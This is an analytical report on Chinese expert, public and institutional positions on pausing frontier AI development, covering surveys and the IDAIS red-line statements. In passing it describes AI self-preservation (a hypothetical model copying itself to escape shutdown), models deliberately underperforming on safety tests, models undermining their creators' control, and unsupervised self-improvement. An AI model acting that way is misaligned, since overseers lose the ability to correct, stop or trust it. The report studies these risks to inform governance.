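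The computation threshold suggested in 2023 would be easier to check, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But it could miss post-training, the further training of an existing model, which can take far less computation than the original run. Alibaba raised the score of Qwen3.8-Max partly this way in 2026. An inspector who counted only the largest runs might certify that everyone had paused while models kept improving.

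### Do present harms matter more?

Liang Zheng thought that regulators should concentrate on the harm generative AI was already doing, and that China was acting quickly enough. He cited the CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, which he said restrained developers in three ways: training data had to come from reliable sources, people had to be told when AI had generated something, and whoever was responsible had to answer for any damage. Liang wanted strict control of AI in high-risk fields and little more than labels for its use in office work and entertainment.

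Regulators of a new technology face the Collingridge dilemma, in which they cannot foresee its effects early on, and by the time they can, changing it is difficult or expensive. Liang also observed that people had nevertheless managed with cars. Manufacturers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and engineers added airbags about a century later. He conceded to Shen that large models were developing unusually fast, which weakens the comparison, and such gradual repair is possible only if the early accidents are survivable.

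Zhang Weiqiang, who headed AI governance research at the Tsinghua spin-off RealAI, preferred technical defences. His company built tools to detect AI-generated content and looked for weaknesses in large models. He said the technology would not be so frightening if people could reliably tell what a machine had made, but admitted that his own side had a long way to go. RealAI had recently made an image model from Meta fail with a small number of deliberately misleading inputs.

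The signatories were also concerned about present harms. Zeng's reasons for a pause included disinformation and the use of AI in place of responsible people, and Zhang Yizhe, who signed despite reservations, was worried about jobs. They saw no need to choose between present and future harms, since a pause would have given regulators time to deal with both. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the case for a halt, because if disinformation and job losses are the main concern, regulators can act on the products without stopping the training of new models.

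### Are large language models a dead end?

In 2023 several Chinese experts doubted that large language models had much to do with real intelligence. Liang compared intelligence to a ball. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, was a pinprick on it, and large models were only the outer layer, far from the core. Zhang Weiqiang attributed the models' tendency to present invented facts confidently to a technical defect and saw no sign of self-awareness in it. If they were right, a model larger than GPT-4 would be a better version of the same tool, and there would be no need to stop anyone from building it.

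Zeng agreed with the premise but still supported the pause. He said that a language model had no concept of "I", could not put itself in another's place and therefore could not understand emotion. He said it was dangerous because people treated it as if it could. This is an effective reply to Liang, because one can think poorly of the models and still want their developers to stop.

The objection has become much harder to defend since then. Alibaba's model now runs experiments on its own training, and according to Faisal, the panellists at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 agreed that the industry already had to deal with AI that builds its own successors. Some doubts remain about the physical world. At the Shanghai Forum in 2026, William Xu, a former director of Huawei, hoped for general AI and superintelligence "as soon as possible" but listed unsolved problems in robotics, including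 a shortage of data. He clearly saw these as obstacles to overcome, and the claim that the technology is far away is of limited use as an argument against banning its development.

### What Chinese developers say they are building

On 24 September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement came out, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that he intended to build superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) calls this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Li (2025) reports in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* that Wu's ultimate aim was AI that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect.

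The full speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, describes three stages. In the first, models learn from humanity's written knowledge. In the second, which Wu thought had already begun, they use tools and carry out tasks in the real world. In the third, they improve themselves, using raw data from the physical world as well as human summaries of it. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data and upgrade their design. Once they passed that point, Wu said, technological progress would be faster than anyone could imagine.

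Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan, about 52 billion dollars, on AI infrastructure over three years. Wu expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He asked how people would live with machines cleverer than themselves, and said he was optimistic. He predicted that every household and factory would have agents and robots working around the clock. He did not discuss how anyone would correct or stop such machines.

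A year later the third stage had begun. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, describes an automated run of more than a month in which Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 rounds of improvement. The model prepared its data, ran experiments and diagnosed its own errors. According to Li's 2026 article, no human took part. The run and other post-training work raised the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index from 40 to 45. In a separate test, the model worked on part of a chip design for over 60 hours and reduced the area by 42 per cent.

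Alibaba was already training its next generation of models, Qwen 4, and planned later models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It also wanted more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Ye (2026) reports in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* that Goldman Sachs put the current figure at 5 to 6 gigawatts. Alibaba had spent half of the 380 billion yuan by the middle of 2026. Wu said that a worldwide supply-chain shortage was limiting Alibaba's computing power, so the company was probably building as fast as it could.

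The superintelligence statement would ban what Wu has described as his company's goal. By supporting it, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are asking for a halt to the declared strategy of a leading Chinese company.

Other Chinese developers create a different problem for a halt by letting anyone download their models for free. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Chen and Gu describe as the largest open model in the world. A government can order a company to stop training, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and some of those people could keep improving the model.

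### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Open release was also the main point of disagreement between Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio when they appeared on a panel in February 2025, before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed the 2023 pause letter, led the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 96 experts contributed. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not yet finished reading the Chinese translation, which was about 400 pages long.

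Fu argued that open models were safer because more people could find and repair their faults, and that the secrecy of the American giants made people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that it was easier to look for problems in the Chinese model DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. They were partly discussing different risks. Outside researchers can inspect an open model for hidden faults, as Fu said, but they cannot stop a criminal from removing its safeguards.

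The BBC presented the exchange as a clash. In her own, friendlier account for Tsinghua CISS, Fu says that Bengio's report had received much attention in China. She explained that Chinese people saw risks on two levels. AI applications were spreading quickly and needed rules, and developing the technology carried its own dangers, including those of general AI. She added geopolitics as a third level and blamed Washington for trying to block China's progress. Zhao reports in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu wanted the two countries to work together against these risks despite bleak prospects.

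Fu did not propose a pause or a ban. She told the audience that the Chinese "move faster" than the West but that the result was "full of problems". She is concerned about loss of control but supports rapid, open development. As a retired official she can speak more freely than a serving one, but nothing she said in Paris would have embarrassed the government.

### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

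The most recent exchange took place on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman disclosed their delays. In *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xie (2026) describes the occasion as an international forum on AI governance organised by Tsinghua and two universities in Hong Kong and Singapore. Xie quotes the hosts on law and education but does not mention the argument about slowing down. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Kanchwala (2026) says that Chinese experts rejected the American calls. Faisal says the same, relying on a report in Hong Kong's main English-language newspaper.

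"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI. He has also lectured the Politburo on the subject. But he wanted to restrict systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives without human permission.

This exception could be wide or narrow. Alibaba's self-improving model changed how it was trained, but as far as the company has said, the model did not choose a new goal, so Gao's second condition would probably not apply. His first condition might apply to almost any frontier model, because large models often acquire abilities that nobody planned. Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If he is right, a regulator could not apply Gao's test before training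 began and would need the power to interrupt training.

Neither man asked for that power. Xue has come closer than Gao to the signatories' view of the danger, but in Hong Kong he gave a warning and did not endorse a halt. Gao's restrictions could prepare for a halt, but only if someone wrote them as rules about training. As they stand, Gao's comments fall short of the third step on the scale, which is expert advice that includes halting.

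Gong Ke spoke at the same forum. *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026) introduces him as a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and the head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy. He objected to a handful of company chiefs setting the pace for everyone and said that evidence and the market should decide it. He suggested civil aviation as a model, since companies there meet strict safety requirements and continue to innovate. The comparison could also support a halt, which he may not have intended, because aviation authorities can ground aircraft. China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash and before the American regulator acted.

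## Surveys: support for a pause among Chinese respondents

Two surveys have asked people in China directly about pausing AI development, one in April 2023 and the other a year later. About a third of respondents supported a pause each time. Both samples were unusual, because nearly everyone in the first already knew about large AI models and everyone in the second studied at one of China's two leading universities. Pollsters questioned broader samples in 2025 and 2026, but none appears to have asked people in China about a pause, a slowdown or a prohibition on superintelligence.

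### The April 2023 survey

Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter, ran the first survey with three colleagues, using an anonymous online questionnaire. By 4 April, six days after the letter became public, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled it in. The main question was whether they supported a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* reports the answers as percentages, from which readers can calculate how many people gave each answer.

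| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Remainder | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters of either kind of pause outnumbered opponents by 14. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the result is a statistical tie.

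The fourth answer makes the result harder to interpret, because a person can want a pause and still doubt that it would work. If Zeng's group had offered only yes or no, the 167 people who gave that answer could have chosen either, and support could have been anywhere from 33 to 63 per cent.

Chinese developers were still behind GPT-4, so people who chose the first answer were mainly asking American companies to stop. Only 32 people chose the second answer, a pause that would also have halted work in Chinese laboratories.

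Among people who worked on large models, 46 per cent opposed a pause. Respondents in psychology, health and the humanities were more favourable to a pause than those in AI and computer science. Supporters wrote that nobody could explain how the models worked, that people might misuse them or lose control of them, and that regulators were not ready. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks or that nobody would really stop. Others thought large models were overrated and gave little cause for worry.

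### Why support for safety rules is not support for a pause

Zeng's group also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model "used in social services", and 514 respondents (91 per cent) said yes. Only 187 had chosen either kind of pause, so at least 327, more than half the sample, wanted the framework without choosing a pause. Among the 173 respondents who opposed a pause outright, 83 per cent wanted the framework.

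These answers are consistent because the framework question is about models in use, and such a framework, like ordinary regulation, would not stop anyone from training a larger model. The question also didn't specify what the framework would contain or cost, and few people will say they oppose ethics and safety in general. The 91 per cent is good evidence that respondents wanted regulation, but almost no evidence about whether they wanted development to stop.

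### How recruitment may have biased the sample

Zeng's group did not report how it recruited the people it surveyed. The respondents were not typical of the population, since 92 per cent had heard of large models and 85 per cent had used a related product.

The group said it shared an earlier survey with friends and contacts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. If it recruited the same way in 2023, many respondents probably knew the researchers or followed their work on AI ethics, which would tend to raise support for both the pause and the framework. The timing would tend to have the same effect, since people who fill in a questionnaire about a foreign letter within a week probably care about the subject. But the sample also included many AI practitioners, who had a professional reason to oppose a pause. Nobody can say which of these opposing biases was larger, so the result cannot be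 taken as representative of Chinese opinion in general.

### Should people develop strong AI?

The earlier survey is the closest researchers have come to asking people in China about a ban on superintelligence. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports answers from 1,032 people questioned between May and July 2021. The survey used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. When asked "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?", 77 per cent of respondents said yes, and 68 per cent said that it "poses existential risks" to humans.

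If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of the sample thought that strong AI would endanger human existence and that people should develop it anyway. The 63 experts, who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, were no more cautious: 79 per cent favoured development and 72 per cent saw an existential risk. Even among humanities and social science scholars, the least enthusiastic group, 64 per cent favoured development.

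Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority view. Their data support this, but the survey does not show what respondents would think of the 2025 superintelligence statement, because it gave them no way to say that they wanted human-level AI but nothing beyond it. Most respondents also thought strong AI was impossible within ten years, and many expected it only after 2050. They approved of a project they considered distant, and might feel differently about one that Alibaba has already announced.

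### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The second survey to ask about a pause is better documented. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* They recruited through online platforms open only to current students of each university and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. Asked whether they would support "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", about 35 per cent of the students agreed, 43 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

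Opposition looks much higher than the 31 per cent in Zeng's survey, but this does not show that opinion had hardened. The students had no option to say that a pause would be ineffective, so those who thought so may have chosen to disagree instead. The question also covered all large-scale systems, including Chinese ones. It specified a worldwide pause, so students did not have to worry about China stopping alone, yet more of them still opposed the pause than supported it.

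Fear of extinction explains only part of the support. When Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", 17 per cent expressed concern and 64 per cent did not, so at least half of those who favoured a pause must have had another reason. Surveillance or loss of privacy was the most common first choice among the risks of AI, at 27 per cent. The 17 per cent is far below the 68 per cent in the 2021 survey, but Zeng and Sun had asked whether machines at least as intelligent as people posed a risk, not whether respondents were worried about it.

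The students also wanted regulation much more than a pause. About 85 per cent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6 per cent disagreed. About 61 per cent disagreed that developers would make AI safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

Corvino and Li compared their result on a pause with American polls and concluded that Americans were more supportive of one, but the questions were different. YouGov (2023) told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter about "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about a pause on "some kinds of AI development". Both the introduction and the narrower proposal probably raised support.

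Corvino and Li took one question, about how much people worried in daily life about the effects of AI, word for word from an American poll. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had put it to 2,444 American adults in April 2023, and 72 per cent said they worried little or not at all. Only 49 per cent of the Chinese students gave a similar answer. Students are not comparable with a whole adult population, and the polls were a year apart, but the result does not fit the common view that Chinese people worry less about AI than Americans do.

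### What pollsters asked in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, an average of about 1,000 per country, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In the results for China, from KPMG's 2025 publication of the same title, 67 per cent of respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, but only 10 per cent believed that the risks outweighed the benefits.

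Sixty-three per cent of the Chinese respondents thought AI regulation was necessary. The figure for all 47 countries was 70 per cent, according to the press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The lower Chinese figure may reflect satisfaction with existing rules, since 69 per cent thought current safeguards were sufficient, and such satisfaction would also give respondents less reason to support a halt.

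The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries every year whether they agree that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 78 per cent agreed in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports an increase of nine points by 2025, which would make the latest figure about 87 per cent, compared with an average of 59 per cent across all the countries. Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data to Stanford but may not have published them itself, so they are harder to check than the rest.

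In September 2026, the state news agency Xinhua publicised a lower figure. Its article *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* reports that 69 per cent of Chinese people believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and suggests reasons including everyday usefulness and stronger legal safeguards. The figure is 18 points below Ipsos's, but the article does not name the pollster or give the exact question, so the difference does not show that optimism fell.

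These questions don't measure support for a halt, because a person can like current AI products and still want developers to wait before building more powerful systems. In Zeng's 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society. Given the figures in the table above, at least 108 of the 187 people who supported a pause also expected a positive effect.

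U.S. pollsters have asked more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, taken weeks before the superintelligence statement. Nobody seems to have published a Chinese equivalent.

### Online panels, political caution and the fear of being left behind

Gillespie and colleagues used online panels of people who had agreed to take surveys. Stanford HAI warns that in emerging economies such surveys can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The Chinese results show signs of this. The KPMG press release reports that 93 per cent of employees in China use AI at work, against 58 per cent worldwide, which is hard to believe of a workforce with so many farmers, builders and drivers. Stanford HAI also notes that data on whole populations show a different pattern,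 with AI use higher in richer countries. The differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education, so Chinese optimism is probably real, but the panels may exaggerate it.

Political caution could also distort the answers. Corvino and Li kept responses anonymous but needed students' WeChat IDs to pay them, and acknowledged that fear of the security services might lead some to give politically acceptable answers. Caution would tend to raise the 85 per cent support for regulation by the Chinese government, which is acceptable to endorse, and lower the 35 per cent support for a pause, which conflicts with the national goal of leading the world in AI. The effect may have been small. In a version of *Survey* posted on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers said that they had not sought official approval and that the students they talked to had seemed amused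 rather than worried.

Honest survey answers can also be misread. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces part of the enthusiasm for AI to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers in state companies lost their jobs while other people grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Someone who thinks this way may call AI beneficial because they see no choice but to use it, and standard survey questions cannot distinguish this from excitement. Similarly, some respondents could reject a pause, or call it ineffective, because they believe technological change is impossible to stop, without being happy about that change.

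### What public opinion can show about policy

Even a perfect survey would be weak evidence about policy in China, because voters cannot replace the national leadership and the Party decides how much weight to give public opinion. Public anger can lead to new rules, as it did over the treatment of delivery workers, but people could see that harm. A pause on training future models has no comparable group of victims to draw attention to it. Censors have also removed posts about self-driving car crashes, so people may hear less about AI failures.

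Official concern can also grow while the public remains optimistic. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the journal did not call for a slowdown. Nothing in the recent polls suggests that the public had demanded such a warning.

Strong public support is one of the 2025 statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition, so a government that wanted to go ahead could cite the 69 per cent or the 87 per cent as evidence of that support. However, the Ipsos respondents were judging products and services they already knew.

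## Joint statements from dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023 to agree on joint statements about frontier AI, in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories do not call for a general pause or a prohibition on superintelligence in any of the statements, but in several they ask governments to prevent or shut down systems that cross a red line. The Chinese signatories include policy advisers and company executives who have no documented signature on the open letters.

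### How the dialogues work

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

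FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised the meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024. Two Chinese institutions, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were partners for the 2025 meeting.

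Diplomats call unofficial meetings of this kind Track II, and official talks Track I. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes a typical one, where former officials, academics and business people from both countries talked off the record in Beijing. IDAIS is more public because its participants publish what they agree on. They speak for themselves, so they can recommend things that neither government supports, but they cannot commit anyone to act.

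Official talks have been much more cautious. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting such incidents. The channel would not restrict AI development, and Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

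The scientists have some contact with Track I (official government diplomacy). They presented their statements to senior Chinese officials at the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. A newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* treated the officials' presence in Beijing as tacit endorsement.

### Who signed from China

IDAIS has published the names and positions of the signatories of the first four statements. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms two signatories from mainland China for the 2026 London statement.

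| Meeting | From mainland China | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 4 of 19 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 of 24 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
| Venice, September 2024 | 11 of 31 | Yao, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang, Fu Ying, Xue, Wang, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
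| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 of 32 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue, Tian Tian, He, Lu, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Gao Qiqi, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Brian Tse |
| London, April 2026 | At least 2 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

Several of these people build large models professionally. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, held those posts when they signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed in Shanghai. No such developers are among the documented Chinese signatories of the pause letter or the superintelligence statement.

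The Shanghai signatories also include Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank that advises on policy, evaluates AI systems and helps set standards. They signed as individuals, but CAICT is more directly involved in making rules than a university is.

### Ditchley Park: shutting down a system and all its copies

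The first statement contains the plainest demand for stopping an AI system in the series. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text in English and Chinese. The scientists recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. Under their proposal, governments would cooperate to create and preserve the ability to do this.

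Developers of the most advanced models would also have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. In the English version, developers "should demonstrate" this to the regulators' satisfaction, while the slightly different Chinese version says they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval. A regulator who can withhold approval during training can stop the training, so the Chinese signatories endorsed something quite close to a conditional halt.

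The scientists didn't say what the red lines were. They said developers should have to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies and derivatives of open models, and governments should monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

The four conveners described the statement differently. Russell said that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio wanted proof of safety before both training and release. Yao spoke of working together to ensure AI progresses safely, and Zhang Ya-Qin called for heavy investment in safety research. All four had signed the same text, but only the Western conveners talked publicly about stopping developers from building systems.

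### The five red lines agreed in Beijing

The scientists met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and specified what AI systems must not do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, and the signatories planned to add more:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems with similar or greater abilities.
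- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
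- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other lines.

The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid models from having certain abilities, so a model can break them in a laboratory without harming anyone. A model that could seek power but never did would comply with the rule on power seeking, which forbids only the action. A regulator can therefore respond to a dangerous ability before an accident, but may discover power seeking only afterwards.

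The other four rules depend on the deception rule, because regulators would rely on tests to find out whether a model can copy itself or attack a network, and a model could pass by performing badly on purpose. Developers would therefore need a way to check that test results reflect a model's full abilities.

Alibaba's recent work is hard to reconcile with the first rule, which requires both human approval and human assistance. Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 rounds of automated improvement in 2026. The run presumably had human approval, since Alibaba started it, but the Chinese press reported that no human took part, which would mean it had no human assistance.

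To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. They also proposed that access to global markets depend on a country's regulations meeting a common standard, as judged by international auditors. They expected this to prevent the development and release of systems that cross a line. This condition could put real pressure on a company that sells abroad, but much less on a government that trains a model for its own use or a company content to sell only in China.

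### What would happen to a model that copied itself?

Suppose a Beijing company is testing a partly trained model. The testers place it in an isolated network, give it routine maintenance work and let it find a message saying that its server will soon be switched off. In 3 of 50 trials, the model copies itself to a second machine and starts the copy.

Nobody has been harmed, but the model has shown an ability that the first red line forbids. Under the Beijing statement, the company would have to demonstrate convincingly, by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that the model will not cross the line. Training it to refuse might not be enough, because a model that refuses to copy itself may still be able to do so. The company could try to remove the ability or abandon the model.

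A domestic regulator, in China probably the CAC, would decide whether the company had succeeded. The regulator would already know about the model, since the company would have had to register the training run, and it would have the power to limit the model's distribution and operation. The international auditors would judge China's rules rather than the model itself, and if the rules fell short, every Chinese developer could lose access to foreign markets.

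The scientists did not specify how often a model has to succeed before it counts as able to copy itself, or whether testers who provide a second machine have given it human assistance. Nor did they say whether training must stop while the company looks for a solution, or how long the company may take to find one. Under the Ditchley Park wording, the regulator would have to shut down the model and the copies on both of its machines at once, while the Beijing wording would let the company keep the model and work on it.

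Even if the model had never copied itself in 50 independent trials, its true success rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model that made thousands of attempts in normal use would probably succeed many times.

### Early warnings in Venice

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024) partly answers the question of when to stop training. It introduces early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

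The signatories suggested that states "could require" independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release, which leaves each government free to decide whether to have such a rule. In the example above, the three successful copies would probably put the model over the threshold. A company subject to the rule would then have to stop training that one model until the experts were satisfied.

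The Venice statement also proposes an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. These authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, drawing up contingency plans and setting "tripwires", a term the statement does not define. Its longer-term proposal is an international system that would prevent the development of models capable of causing a global catastrophe.

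Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the statement with the scientists and discussed the proposals with them and a group of policymakers. Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the meeting but is not on the published list of signatories. He praised the dialogues for giving governments, including China's, a credible source to draw on, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

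### Deception in Shanghai, attackers in London

The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 wrote that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had placed most such risks in the future. The signatories asked for rigorous testing before release, monitoring afterwards and research into systems that are safe by design. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. These demands largely repeated those made in Beijing and Venice. The evidence of deception was new. It made the fifth red line more urgent but also showed how hard it would be to enforce.

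The London statement of April 2026, on AI-enabled attacks, is narrower. The closest it comes to a halt is a proposal that governments and developers jointly define thresholds for cyberattack capability. According to the text published by Tsinghua AIR, a model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing, and the developer would delay its release, though not necessarily permanently. The scientists considered the delay especially important for open models, because nobody can recall them after release. They wanted a "legal compact" to impose these duties, since voluntary commitments alone would not be enough.

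A company could keep training during such a delay, so the London demand is milder than those made at Ditchley Park and Venice. The scientists were discussing misuse of finished models, for which the release date matters more than the training date, so the milder demand does not show that they had lost interest in stopping development. They also warned that loss of control was still to come and that preparation had to start before the capabilities appeared.

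For biology, they suggested tiered oversight, modelled on the safety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Authorities would get early access to the most worrying models so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. Chinese and American laboratories already use such levels for viruses, so the idea could be easier to agree on than a red line about power seeking.

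### The paper that asked governments to prepare for a halt

Chinese scientists also co-wrote an academic paper that calls for governments to have the power to halt AI development. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first circulated in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley Park meeting, and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as those that could escape human control, the *Science* version says governments must be prepared to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections are ready. It says governments should acquire this power now, along with the power to license development.

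Four of the 25 co-authors worked in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, then at the East China University of Political Science and Law. Tsinghua's school of public policy later published a full Chinese translation of the paper by Bengio and colleagues.

The paper proposes tying a halt to what AI can do, through policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and loosen if progress is slow. A government could adopt such a policy without believing that dangerous AI is near, so Beijing might find it easier to accept than a pause with a starting date. In the meantime, companies would make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if they found specific dangerous abilities in their models.

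This paper is a modest example of the third step of the foothold scale, which includes expert advice to prepare for a halt. Xue, an outside adviser to the State Council, put his name to a recommendation that governments should be able to stop development. The paper addresses all governments, and it doesn't show that Xue gave Chinese officials the same advice in private.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

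In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue signed it.

Chinese institutions also signed, though they had signed neither of the two 2023 lists. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, signed as well. Z.ai and PauseAI could both sign because the organisers did not endorse any specific red line. They gave examples, such as barring AI from nuclear launch decisions, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

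eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* summarises the organisers' suggested route to a treaty. A few countries would draft red lines, scientists would publish standards for verifying them, and international forums would endorse them in 2026. Negotiations on a binding treaty would follow.

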